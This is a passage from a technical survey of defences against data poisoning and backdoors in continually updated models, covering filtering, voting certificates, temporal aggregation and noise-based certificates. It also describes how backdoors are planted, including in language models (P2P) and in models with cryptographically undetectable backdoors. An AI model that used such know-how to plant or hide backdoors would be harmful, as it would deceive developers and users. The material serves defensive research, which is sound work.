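Early stopping works only when the share of poison is small. When 3% of clients were malicious, a digit classifier reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. When 25% were malicious, it learned the backdoor faster than the main task. Filtering is therefore needed to reduce the share. Each client sends the server the average features of its samples in the target class, and the server uses SPECTRE to exclude the most unusual clients.

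If the main model's accuracy on the target class changes by more than two percentage points between rounds, the server assumes that the data has changed, discards the shadow model and trains a new one. This also removes any poison that the old shadow model had absorbed. In the example above, a shadow model trained on only ten updates would have absorbed about 20 poisoned samples, however long the main model had been in use. The method can restart because the shadow model only has to recognise one class in current data. A learner that must remember old tasks would forget them if it were restarted in this way.

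The table compares attack success in per cent for shadow learning and for SPECTRE alone, applied to the same averaged features.

| Dataset | SPECTRE, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% | SPECTRE, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (EMNIST) | 99 | 0.7 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76 | 1.4 | 91 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 8 | 85 | 22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 55 | 7 | 68 | 15 |

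Shadow learning kept clean accuracy on the digits above 99.5% even with 45% malicious clients. The method assumes that the server receives each client's contribution separately and is given an upper limit, below one half, on the share of malicious clients. It also assumes that malicious clients can choose their data but otherwise follow the protocol. The basic version must also be given the target class. An extended version starts with a set of candidate classes instead. It kept attack success near zero with up to nine of the ten digits as candidates, but was somewhat weaker with all ten.

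Wang and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. One knew when the server was fitting its filter and used more malicious clients during that period, while keeping their average share at 30%. Attack success stayed below 5% while the malicious share in that period was under 40%, and rose when the share was somewhat higher. Another attacker trained the poisoned samples' features to resemble clean ones, but succeeded at most about 7% of the time.

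The defence did much worse when honest clients lost most of their images of the target class while malicious clients kept all their poisoned images. Poisoned images then made up 64% of the samples labelled as the target class, and the attack succeeded 75% of the time. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the success rate to 34% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A more private variant, in which clients average features over all their data, also failed when clients held different mixes of digits, with attack success rates from 57% to 74%.

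Wang and colleagues prove that if clean and poisoned features come from two bell-shaped distributions whose centres are far enough apart, filtering reduces the poisoned share from $\alpha$ to at most a constant times $\alpha^m$. The power $m$ can be larger when the centres are farther apart. The guarantee holds with probability 9/10, so if the server had to refit the filter ten times and the failures were independent, the probability that all ten succeed would be about 35%. The theorem also requires on the order of $d^2/\alpha^3$ clients for $d$ features. With 32 features and $\alpha = 0.15$, that is about 300,000 clients, ignoring constant factors, while the experiments used 50 per round.

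They also prove that early stopping gives a simple two-layer network the correct label with high probability, even on triggered inputs. The result holds when the poisoned share is at most $1/(4(L-1))$ for $L$ classes, or about 2.8% for ten. This resembles a certificate, since it sets limits on both the poison and the trigger. But the clean data must also fall into tight clusters separated by more than the size of the trigger, and few real datasets meet this condition.

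### Purification with selective recovery

Lin and colleagues' defence, published in September 2026, is designed for learners that must remember old tasks. It keeps a large pretrained image network fixed and adds a small network, called an expert, for each task. The developer freezes each expert when its task ends. This prevents forgetting, but a backdoor in a frozen expert would be permanent, so the defence has to remove the poison before training.

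The purification step first sets aside samples whose labels do not belong to the current task. It then uses the network's features to split each remaining class into two clusters. If the clusters are similar in size and the class is not unusually large, the developer keeps the whole class. Otherwise, the developer sets aside the tighter cluster, assuming that a shared trigger gives poisoned images similar features.

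After training the new expert on the remaining samples, the developer tries to recover some of those set aside. Each set-aside sample gets a new label from the expert most confident about it, and returns to training if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as a reference gradient for that label. At prediction time, the system chooses an expert by finding the class whose average features are closest to the input's.

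Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of every task on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, split into 5, 10 and 20 tasks. With their new defence, attack success ranged from 0.07% to 1.20% across three attacks, including BadNets and the latent attack, and clean accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. The eleven methods they compared it with were usually much less accurate on the two larger datasets. Each entry in the main results comes from a single training run, and the new defence made six passes over the data instead of the standard one.

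An experiment with three runs per variant gives better evidence for purification. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, attack success was 27.5% for the same expert architecture without purification or recovery and 0.08% for the full defence. Recovery made no clear difference. Without it, accuracy was 91.4% rather than 91.2% and attack success was 0.14% rather than 0.08%, well within the variation between runs. However, recovery raised accuracy from 62% to 91% in a separate single-run test, so its value remains unclear.

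The benchmarks may also make the poison easier to find than it would be in practice, because each class belongs to only one task. In one of Lin and colleagues' diagnostic tests, all the poisoned images had the same target label, so the label check alone finds every poisoned image outside the target's own task. In the running example, all ten digits arrive every week, so this check would find nothing, and the clustering step would have to pick out two poisoned images rather than 5% of the data.

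### Theorems about poison that stands out

Lin and colleagues support each part of their defence with a theorem. For purification, let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average features of clean and poisoned samples in a class, and let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ measure how widely each group spreads. They assume that $\Delta > \sigma_c + \sigma_p$. The theorem states that clustering separates the two groups with probability at least $1-\delta$ if also

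$$\Delta > 2\left(\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m_c}}+\sigma_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m_p}}\right),$$

where $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned samples. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 500 poisoned samples, the poison's term is only $0.24\,\sigma_p$. For two poisoned samples, it is $3.8\,\sigma_p$. The guarantee is therefore harder to obtain against a smaller attack, while a certificate becomes easier to obtain as the budget shrinks.

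The proof is also incomplete because it shows that the centres of the two groups stay apart, but not that each sample is closer to its own group's centre. If both groups are normally distributed along the line between their centres, with $\sigma_c = \sigma_p$, then about 16% of each group lies closer to the other group's centre at the smallest distance the assumption allows. The theorem also does not prove that the tighter cluster contains the poison, even if the clustering is perfect.

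The theorem for recovery assumes that the gradients of wrongly labelled samples differ enough from the class reference. But the defence compares only the directions of gradients, so it cannot detect a difference in length. The gradient comparison also adds less than it seems to. For the row of classifier weights that the defence examines, the gradient is the feature vector multiplied by a number:

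$$\nabla = (p_y - 1)\,h(x),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the new label and $h(x)$ is the feature vector. Because $p_y - 1$ is negative for both the sample and the reference, the angle between their gradients equals the angle between their feature vectors. Purification and recovery therefore both depend on how features look, and poison with features close to those of clean samples could pass both checks. The remaining theorem, about choosing an expert, assumes that the experts' reference points are well separated and that the input's features have not moved far from the correct one.

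Unlike a certificate, which covers every poisoned dataset within its budget, these theorems cover only datasets in which the poisoned samples stand out from clean ones. The attacker chooses the poison, so they can stay within a budget of two samples a week and still violate this assumption by making the poisoned samples' features resemble clean ones. A budget is also an assumption about the attacker, but a developer can sometimes enforce it, for example by limiting how many samples each verified account can submit. The developer cannot enforce separation between poisoned and clean features, because checking it requires already knowing which samples are poisoned.

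Lin and colleagues acknowledge that purification may work less well against triggers that leave features close to those of clean samples, and that they did not fully test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. Their experiments are good evidence that the defence works against the three attacks they tried, but the theorems do not show that it works against all attacks.

### Overriding a trigger in language models

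*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the poison in the data instead of filtering it out. Before fine-tuning a language model, the developer adds a harmless trigger of their own to 20–30% of the training samples and gives those samples new labels. In a task with the labels 0 and 1, for example, 0 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 3. After fine-tuning, the developer adds the same trigger to every input and reads only the new labels. The attacker's trigger was linked to an old label, so it should have less influence on the new ones. For text generation, the developer adds a prefix to the answer instead of changing a label.

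Zhao and colleagues tested P2P on models with about eight billion weights, using six attacks that mostly poisoned 2% of the data. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. With P2P, success ranged from 0% to about 20%, with the highest rate on a small set of customer reviews. It was at most 2% for news classification and 0.8% for mathematics problems. Clean accuracy rarely fell by more than two or three percentage points, and it rose slightly on one sentiment benchmark. Few defences have been tested on this range of tasks with models of this size.

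The main experiments fine-tune each model once, against attacks that predate P2P, so they test neither repeated updates nor an attacker who adapts to the defence. Both matter for a continual learner, because an attacker who discovers the developer's trigger could use it to poison the next update and target the new labels directly. Zhao and colleagues define a "security boundary" under which attack success ideally tends to zero as training continues, but the definition includes no poisoning budget, so it does not specify how much poison the defence can withstand.

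### Guarantees for detection

A guarantee can also apply to detecting a backdoor in a finished model. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduces a detector for a user who receives a classifier without its training data. The attacker may have controlled the entire training process, so the guarantee covers some attackers that certificates for data poisoning exclude.

The detector takes one correctly classified sample from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the model predicts each class. It averages these frequencies over the samples and uses the largest average as its score. A backdoored model may assign noisy samples from many classes to the target class, which raises the score. The user trains clean models on a small set of trusted data for comparison, and conformal prediction flags a model whose score is unusually high relative to theirs.

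Let $\tau$ be the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let $\pi$ be the lowest probability, over the chosen samples, that the model still predicts the target class when noise is added to a triggered sample. The detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the size of the trigger, in Euclidean distance, is less than

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right),$$

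where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 1.8. If noise disrupts the trigger more often, so that $\pi = 0.6$, it covers only those up to 0.8. In neither case does it cover the three-by-three white square described earlier, which has size 3.

Xiang and colleagues planted random triggers of size at most 0.75 in classifiers for four image datasets. The detector was guaranteed to detect 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks, and it actually detected 100%, 100%, 98% and 72%. For an ordinary BadNets patch on traffic signs, it detected 90% of attacks, but the guarantee covered only 15%. It missed WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, because even light noise disrupts the WaNet trigger.

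A backdoor outside the detection guarantee can succeed every time without being detected, whereas a certificate against poisoning limits attack success even when no one notices the attack. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to block. No one has yet shown that the two guarantees together cover every attack.

Repeated updates also raise the number of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer who inspects a clean model every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Xiang and colleagues detect more attacks by ignoring the highest 20% of the comparison scores, but this raises the limit on the false-alarm rate to about 24%, even with many comparison models. On CIFAR-10, they measured a false-alarm rate of 25%.

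Cryptography limits what any such inspection can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a model can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in it. No efficient test that only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from the honestly trained version. For one simple type of model, the paper proves that even a user who sees all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the two versions apart. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. They do not contradict Xiang and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only small triggers that survive noise.

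Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, so their result is not about data poisoning. In the running example, the developer runs the training honestly and the attacker can add only two samples a week. The result matters, however, if the developer started from a model that someone else trained, because inspecting that model before the first update could not rule out a backdoor.

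## Certificates from voting

A filter can fail because the attacker chooses what the poison looks like. The developer can instead limit each sample's influence by training many separate models and giving each sample to only one of them. The models vote on every prediction, so a few poisoned samples can change only a few votes. The resulting certificate requires no assumption about the poison except how many samples are poisoned.

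### One sample, one vote

The standard version comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The developer chooses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number, and uses the number to assign the sample to one of $k$ groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The developer trains one base model on each group, runs all $k$ models on each test input, and outputs the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label with the lower index wins.

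Inserting or removing one sample changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $n_2$ the number for its closest rival. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. After $r$ insertions or removals, the winner still has at least $n_1-r$ votes and the rival has at most $n_2+r$. The label therefore cannot change as long as

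$$r \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-e}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $e$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. This is the certified radius.

Suppose 200 base models vote 150 to 50 that an image shows a 3 rather than a 7. The radius is 50, because 50 poisoned samples could at worst produce a 100-to-100 tie, which the 3 wins. With two poisoned samples a week, as in the running example, this covers 25 weeks. If the rival were a 1, it would win the tie, so the radius would be 49 and the certificate would cover 24 weeks. As before, altering an existing sample counts as two changes, so the 150-to-50 vote against the 7 covers only 25 altered samples.

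The hash function does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can put each poisoned sample in a different group, but the formula already covers this case. An attacker who puts a thousand samples into one group still controls only one vote.

The drawback is that each base model learns from very little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for single training runs on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median radius is the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last column converts this radius into weeks, assuming two insertions a week.

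| Dataset | Base models | Samples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Weeks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 224 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 254 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 4 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 | 10 |

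The radius cannot exceed $k/2$, so a large radius requires many models. But with more models, each gets less data, and at some point they become too inaccurate to agree. On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 models reduced both the accuracy and the median radius. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on only 45% of images, so fewer than half the images could be both correctly classified and certified at any budget.

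Computation is less of an obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They divided the width of each base model's layers by $\sqrt{k}$. Training 16 of these narrower models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, but prediction took six to eight times as long.

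The formula pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned sample is always enough to change a base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about each model's internals to calculate the vote's actual robustness when the attacker can only change labels. But there may be little room for improvement against general poisoning. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture holds, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the base models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

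Voting can also help when the certificate no longer holds. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text by having the models vote on each token (a word or part of a word). The experiment poisoned 10% of the preference data used to tune a language model with a billion weights. Depending on the attacker's target, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model at the lower of two randomness settings, and at most 1.6% of the time against a vote of 20. With that much data poisoned, some poison almost certainly reached all 20 models, so counting the affected models would give no guarantee, and the improvement was observed only for this attack.

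### Keeping the votes separate over many updates

Levine and Feizi's theorem is about one training run on a fixed dataset. To extend it to a continual learner, let $D^i_t$ be the samples from week $t$ that the hash assigns to group $i$. Each base model follows its own copy of the update rule,

$$(w^i_{t-1},\, D^i_t,\, M^i_{t-1}) \;\mapsto\; (w^i_t,\, M^i_t),$$

with its own weights $w^i$ and its own storage $M^i$. If the attacker never adds, removes or changes a sample in group $i$, then $D^i_1$ is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so are the weights and storage after week 1. The same argument then applies to week 2, and to every week after that. After any number of updates, the attacker has influenced at most as many base models as there are poisoned samples, and the radius formula applies to the latest vote without any change.

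Each base model can therefore be any kind of continual learner within its own group. It can replay old samples or penalise weight changes. A poisoned sample still affects only one vote, even if the model replays it fifty times. An attacker who delays a genuine upload by a week also affects only one vote, because the sample keeps its hash and so stays in the same group.

Training has to be deterministic for this argument to work. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each group before training and fix the random seed for each model. In a continual learner, the seeds must also be fixed in advance for every update, and the number of training steps must depend only on the group's own data. Otherwise a model's vote could change even though its group contained no poison.

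The separation between models must also be complete. Levine and Feizi found that the code on which they based their digit classifier rescaled images using averages from the whole training set, even when it trained on a subset. One inserted image would have changed those averages and therefore the input to every base model. They fixed this by computing the averages separately for each group. The change in any model would probably have been tiny, but the proof counts a model as affected if its training could differ at all.

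*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives a general form of the condition, for data such as graphs in which samples depend on each other. A sample's group must not depend on the value of any other sample, and the defender must know the largest number of groups, $d$, that one poisoned sample can affect. Each poisoned sample can then change up to $d$ votes, so the radius shrinks to

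$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-e}{2d} \right\rfloor.$$

With a vote of 150 to 50, the certified radius is 50 if each poisoned sample can affect only one model ($d=1$) and 25 if it can affect two ($d=2$). If all 200 models replay samples from one shared store, any of them may train on a poisoned sample in it, so $d=200$ and the radius is zero. The radius is also zero if the replayed images come from one generator trained on every group's data.

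A shared store can invalidate the proof even if each model replays only its own samples. If the store has a fixed size, a new poisoned sample in one group may displace a clean sample from another, which changes how the other group's model trains even though it never trains on the poisoned sample. Each model therefore needs its own allotment of storage.

Base models can share some samples and still give a useful certificate if the developer limits the sharing by design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample in a fixed number of base models and, by choosing the overlaps carefully, obtains better certificates than Levine and Feizi's method. Ordinary shared replay does not limit how many base models can train on a sample.

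Base models have the most to gain from sharing features, which would solve the shortage of data. Levine and Feizi tested this in a variant of their method where all base models use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels are split into groups. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 45% to 89%, and the median radius was 392 changed labels. But this variant covers only attackers who change labels. The attacker in the running example inserts new images, and a single one could alter the shared features and therefore every vote.

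The base models can safely share features that were fixed before the stream began, such as those of a large pretrained network. The certificate then covers only poisoning in the stream, because poisoned pretraining data would affect all the base models.

Even with complete separation, the count of affected models never goes down. A base model that received one poisoned sample in week 1 still counts as affected in week 300, although it may have forgotten the sample long ago. In the running example, the attacker could affect all 200 models by week 100, and the certificate for the 150-to-50 vote no longer holds after week 25.

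### Covering the trigger

A voting certificate for a clean image of a 3 does not cover the same image with a white square added as a trigger. But the defender can count the votes on the triggered image when it arrives, without knowing that it contains a trigger. If the certified radius is large enough, the majority label is the same as it would have been without poisoning. Wang and Feizi, in their study of practical aspects, therefore say that voting also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data.

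That assumption can fail, since small changes to an input can mislead a clean model too. The defender also cannot know in advance how many triggered images will have a large enough radius. Many may not, because the trigger can change or split the votes of some clean base models.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) closes this gap by adding a second proof. After the base models vote, the defender uses an existing verification method to try to prove, for each model separately, that its label would stay the same under every allowed change to the input, such as any patch up to a given size. If the proof fails, the defender treats that model as abstaining.

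Let $N_1$ be the number of models that are certified in this way and vote for the winning label, $N_2$ the number certified for the rival, and $N_3$ the number that abstain. In the worst case, the trigger brings all the abstaining models over to the rival, and each poisoned sample moves one more vote. The radius is therefore

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-e}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

and there is no certificate if the numerator is negative. Suppose that in the vote of 150 to 50, the verification fails for 30 of the models in the majority and 10 in the minority. Then $N_1=120$, $N_2=40$ and $N_3=40$, so the radius falls from 50 to 20, and the certificate covers ten weeks instead of 25. In exchange, it now covers the trigger as well as the poison.

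Zhang and colleagues choose as the rival the label with the second-highest number of votes, including votes from uncertified models. This can overstate the radius when there are more than two classes. For example, suppose ten models are certified for a 3, four are certified for an 8, and five uncertified models vote for a 7. Their rule takes the 7 as the rival and gives a radius of 2. But a trigger could make all five uncertified models vote for an 8, and a single poisoned sample could then put the 8 ahead by ten votes to nine. Choosing the rival with the most certified votes avoids this error.

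Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on data they had poisoned. One experiment used BadNets patches of eight by eight pixels on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. Another used a malware detector with 0.1% of its training data poisoned and a trigger that altered three features of a program. An attack succeeds if the trigger makes the model misclassify an input it would otherwise have classified correctly.

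| Data | Defence | Attack success | Correct on triggered inputs | No answer on triggered inputs | Correct on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 95.5 | 4.5 | – | 89.7 |
| Photographs | Voting alone | 6.2 | 24.6 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Photographs | PECAN | 0.9 | 22.9 | 77.3 | 69.6 |
| Malware | None | 67.2 | 32.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Malware | Voting alone | 33.9 | 41.9 | 24.2 | 79.1 |
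| Malware | PECAN | 2.2 | 29.5 | 68.4 | 42.4 |

PECAN's entries for triggered photographs sum to about 101%, so at least one must be slightly wrong. The malware results show most clearly why voting alone is not enough. A third of the triggered malware got past the vote even though the poisoning was within the budget it was meant to certify, so the trigger itself must have changed the result.

PECAN blocks most of these attacks by abstaining. It also abstains on 56% of clean programs, compared with 5% for voting alone. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, attack success rose to 25%. Frequent abstention is expected given how much poison the certificate had to cover. The training set contains 600,000 programs, so poisoning 0.1% of it alters 600 samples, which count as 600 removals and 600 insertions. With 3,000 base models, PECAN answers only if the winning label's lead, minus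 the number of base models that abstain, is at least 2,400 votes.

On handwritten digits, PECAN cut attack success from 85% to 0.5%, but voting alone did just as well. Zhang and colleagues had tuned PECAN's patch check, and the best setting for the digits made PECAN equivalent to plain voting, so this result is not evidence for the second proof.

The verification step also limits the size of the models. Of the two methods that Zhang and colleagues used, one works only with simple networks, and the other handles networks about as large as ResNet-50 but requires a special architecture. With a stronger general-purpose verifier, certifying one small photograph for 100 ResNet models would take 42 minutes. Continual learning adds to this time, because each proof applies to one set of weights and the defender has to repeat it for every model that an update changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor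 Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* avoids verifying each model by adding random noise to the test input, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

### Dividing the data by date

Grouping samples by hash limits the damage from a few poisoned ones, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can upload thousands in a single week, because some would land in every group. Temporal aggregation, which Wang and Feizi designed for attacks with limited timing, divides the data by date instead. They measure timing by earliness, the number of periods from the first poisoned sample to now, and duration, the number from the first poisoned sample to the last. Both counts include the first and last periods.

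At the end of each period, the developer trains one new base model on the data from the last $n$ periods and keeps the earlier models. The latest $k$ base models then vote.

Wang and Feizi prove one theorem for each limit. An attack with an earliness of at most $\tau$ can influence only the newest $\tau$ models, since the others were finished before it began. Let $A$ be the number of votes for the winning label among the older models, and $B$ the number for a rival. In the worst case, all the newer models vote for the rival, so the label is safe if, for every rival,

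$$A \;\ge\; B + \min(\tau,k) + e,$$

where $e$ again allows for ties.

The other theorem covers an attack that may have happened at any time but lasted at most $\tau$ periods. Each model learns from $n$ periods, so the attack can influence up to $\tau+n-1$ consecutive models. The defender considers every possible position of such a run and counts $A$ and $B$ among the models outside it. The label is safe if

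$$A \;\ge\; B + \min(\tau+n-1,\,k) + e$$

for every position and every rival. Neither condition involves the number of poisoned samples.

Suppose 24 monthly models, each trained on one month of data, vote 20 to 4, and the four dissenters are the oldest. If the attacker may have influenced the newest $\tau$ models, the others still provide $20-\tau$ votes for the winner and four for the rival. The condition becomes

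$$20-\tau \;\ge\; 4+\tau+e,$$

so the label is safe from any attack with an earliness of up to eight months, or seven if the rival would win a tie. It doesn't matter whether the attacker uploaded ten samples in that time or ten million.

The result depends on which models dissent. If the four dissenters were the newest models instead, the vote would tolerate an earliness of up to 12 months, because the newest models already vote for the rival in the worst case.

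The vote also tolerates an attack lasting up to eight months when the dissenting models are the oldest. If each model learned from three months of data, this limit on duration would fall to six months, because a six-month attack could then influence eight models. The limit on earliness would stay at eight months.

Wang and Feizi train each base model separately, whereas a continual learner would start each month's training from the previous month's weights. The earliness theorem still holds in this case, although they do not discuss it. The proof only requires that each model was finished before any later data arrived, which is true of every saved version of a continual learner. The theorem also holds if the models share a replay store, because the store cannot contain samples from the future. If training is deterministic, a developer could therefore save a copy of the model every month and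 let the last 24 copies vote, without changing how the model learns.

The duration theorem does not hold when the vote is among successive copies of one continually trained model. A one-month attack two years ago would influence that month's weights and, through them, every later copy. If the models were trained separately, the attack would stop affecting the vote once the models trained on its data had dropped out.

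Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on their news benchmark, which contains 191,939 headlines from 71 months. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. A fixed pretrained language model turned the headlines into features, and each base model was a simple classifier trained on those features. The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, reached 54.09% accuracy.

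With 24 base models, each trained on one month, temporal aggregation lost little accuracy. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the proof covered attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi measure this share relative to the baseline, so even the best possible result would leave almost half of the headlines without a correct, certified label.

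Temporal aggregation has the opposite weakness to the hash. An attacker who adds one sample a month influences all 24 models within two years, after which neither theorem guarantees anything. In the 20-to-4 example, the certificate fails at the ninth monthly sample. With 200 hashed models and a vote of 150 to 50, the certificate would hold against the same attack for more than four years.

### Dividing by date and by hash

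Wang and Feizi note that a defender can limit both the time span of an attack and its number of samples. The two ways of dividing the data can also be combined. The scheme below is derived from the proofs above and is not a published defence, and no one appears to have tested it.

Each week, the developer uses a hash to split the new samples into $m$ groups and trains one new base model on each group, starting from fixed weights that the attacker cannot have influenced. The models from the latest $W$ weeks vote, which makes $mW$ voters, and each week the oldest $m$ drop out. Every sample reaches exactly one voter, and after $W$ weeks it reaches none. If the attacker inserts at most $b$ samples a week, then in week $t$ the number of voters under the attacker's influence is at most

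$$\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} b_s \;\le\; bW,$$

where $b_s$ is the number of samples inserted in week $s$. The label of an input is certified in week $t$ if this number is no larger than the radius of that week's vote. Poison from before the window doesn't appear in the sum, so the bound does not weaken as $t$ grows.

With eight groups and a window of 25 weeks, there are 200 voters. A vote of 150 to 50 tolerates 50 poisoned samples if the winner also wins ties, and the attacker in the running example can place exactly 50 in the window. The certificate therefore holds in week 25 and in any later week when the vote is as one-sided. If separate hashed models instead keep learning from the whole stream, a certificate from the same vote lapses in week 26.

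The table shows how many voters different attacks can influence under each scheme. The hashed models learn from the whole stream, and each monthly model learns from one month.

| | Hash only, 200 voters | Date only, 24 monthly voters | Both, 8 groups × 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example vote | 150 to 50 | 20 to 4 | 150 to 50 |
| Voters it can afford to lose | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| Two samples a week for the past year | 104 | 12 | 50 |
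| Two samples a week for ten years | 200 | 24 | 50 |
| Unlimited samples, one week last month | 200 | 1 | 8 |
| Unlimited samples, one week three years ago | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Only the combined scheme withstands all four attacks. It can also withstand mixed attacks, such as three weeks of unlimited poisoning (24 voters) plus 26 single poisoned samples in other weeks.

A longer window does not allow more poison per week. Let $\mu$ be the winner's lead as a share of all votes, which is 0.5 in the example. Ignoring ties and rounding, the radius is $\mu mW/2$, so the condition $bW \le \mu mW/2$ simplifies to

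$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2b}{\mu}.$$

The window length $W$ cancels out, so two poisoned samples a week and a lead of one half require at least eight groups whether the window is one week or 100.

If $N$ samples arrive each week, each voter trains on about $N/m$ of them, which is at most $\mu N/(2b)$. With 2,000 samples a week, two of them poisoned, each voter gets 250. The developer could instead retrain 200 hashed models every week on all the data in the 25-week window, but each would still get 50,000/200 = 250 samples. The share of poison in the stream therefore limits the training data per voter. For handwritten digits, 250 samples should be plenty, since Levine and Feizi's digit models were right 77% of the time after training on 50. Their CIFAR-10 models, trained on 200 samples each, were right only 35% of the time, and such models would rarely produce a lead of one half.

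After 25 weeks, no voter has learned from the original data, so the system forgets any task that does not recur. If the digit 8 appeared only in week 3, then from week 28 onwards no voter would have seen one. The certificate lasts only because the scheme allows this forgetting, which continual learning is mainly meant to prevent.

Whether discarding old data reduces accuracy depends on the data. In Wang and Feizi's benchmark, a classifier trained on the latest month of headlines was 59% accurate on world news, while one trained on the latest twelve months was 26% accurate. For travel headlines, accuracy rose from 52% to 62% with the longer period. When old data lowers accuracy, discarding it may also strengthen the certificate, because models trained on it tend to vote against the leading class and reduce its lead.

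A developer who needs the model to retain old tasks could give every voter the same archive of old samples. The certificate would remain valid only if the attacker could not influence the archive's contents or how the developer selected them. Someone would have to check each sample that came from the stream, and clean-label attacks are designed to pass such checks.

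## Noise certificates over many updates

The developer can also train on all the data together and use random noise to mask each sample's effect, instead of confining each poisoned sample to one base model as in voting. In DP-SGD, the most common method, the developer shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a maximum length (clipping), sums the gradients, and adds noise to the sum before each model update. Because of the noise, repeated training on the same data would produce different models, and these models can vote on an input. The certificate specifies how much poisoning the vote can withstand without changing its winner.

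Rose and Oprea prove noise certificates for one training run on a fixed dataset, as does *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. In a continual learner, new poison adds to any effect that earlier poison left in the weights, so the developer also needs a rule for adding up the poison's influence across updates.

### How influence adds up

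Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure a sample's influence by a single number, $\mu$. They guarantee that an observer who sees the trained model will find it at least as hard to tell whether the sample was in the training data as to tell, from one random draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on $\mu$. They consider a $\mu$ of up to 0.5 reasonably private, and a $\mu$ of 6 almost no protection.

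The same number limits how far a vote can shift. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible training runs on the received data would label an image as a 3. If removing the poison changes the data by a total influence of at most $m$, the share without the poison is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-m\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, the 3 keeps its majority as long as $m<\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $p=0.99$, this limit is 2.33.

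Dong and colleagues prove that $b$ samples in the same update have an influence of at most $b\mu$. Across updates, the squares of the influences add up. If the attacker inserts $b_t$ samples in update $t$ and the learner never uses a sample in more than one update, the total is therefore at most

$$m=\mu\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_T^2}.$$

Influence grows more slowly across updates because each update adds fresh noise. After $T$ equally poisoned updates, the attacker's total shift is $T$ times the shift from one update, but the standard deviation of the total noise is only $\sqrt{T}$ times that of one update. The ratio of shift to noise therefore grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

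This calculation applies these rules to the running example and is not from a published study. Suppose each inserted sample has an influence of 0.05 over a whole update, so two have 0.1. With two classes and a vote share of 0.99, the certificate holds while $0.1\sqrt{T}<2.326$, which covers 541 weekly updates, or more than ten years. A developer who treated all the poisoned samples as one group would get a total influence of $0.1\,T$ and a certificate for only 23 weeks.

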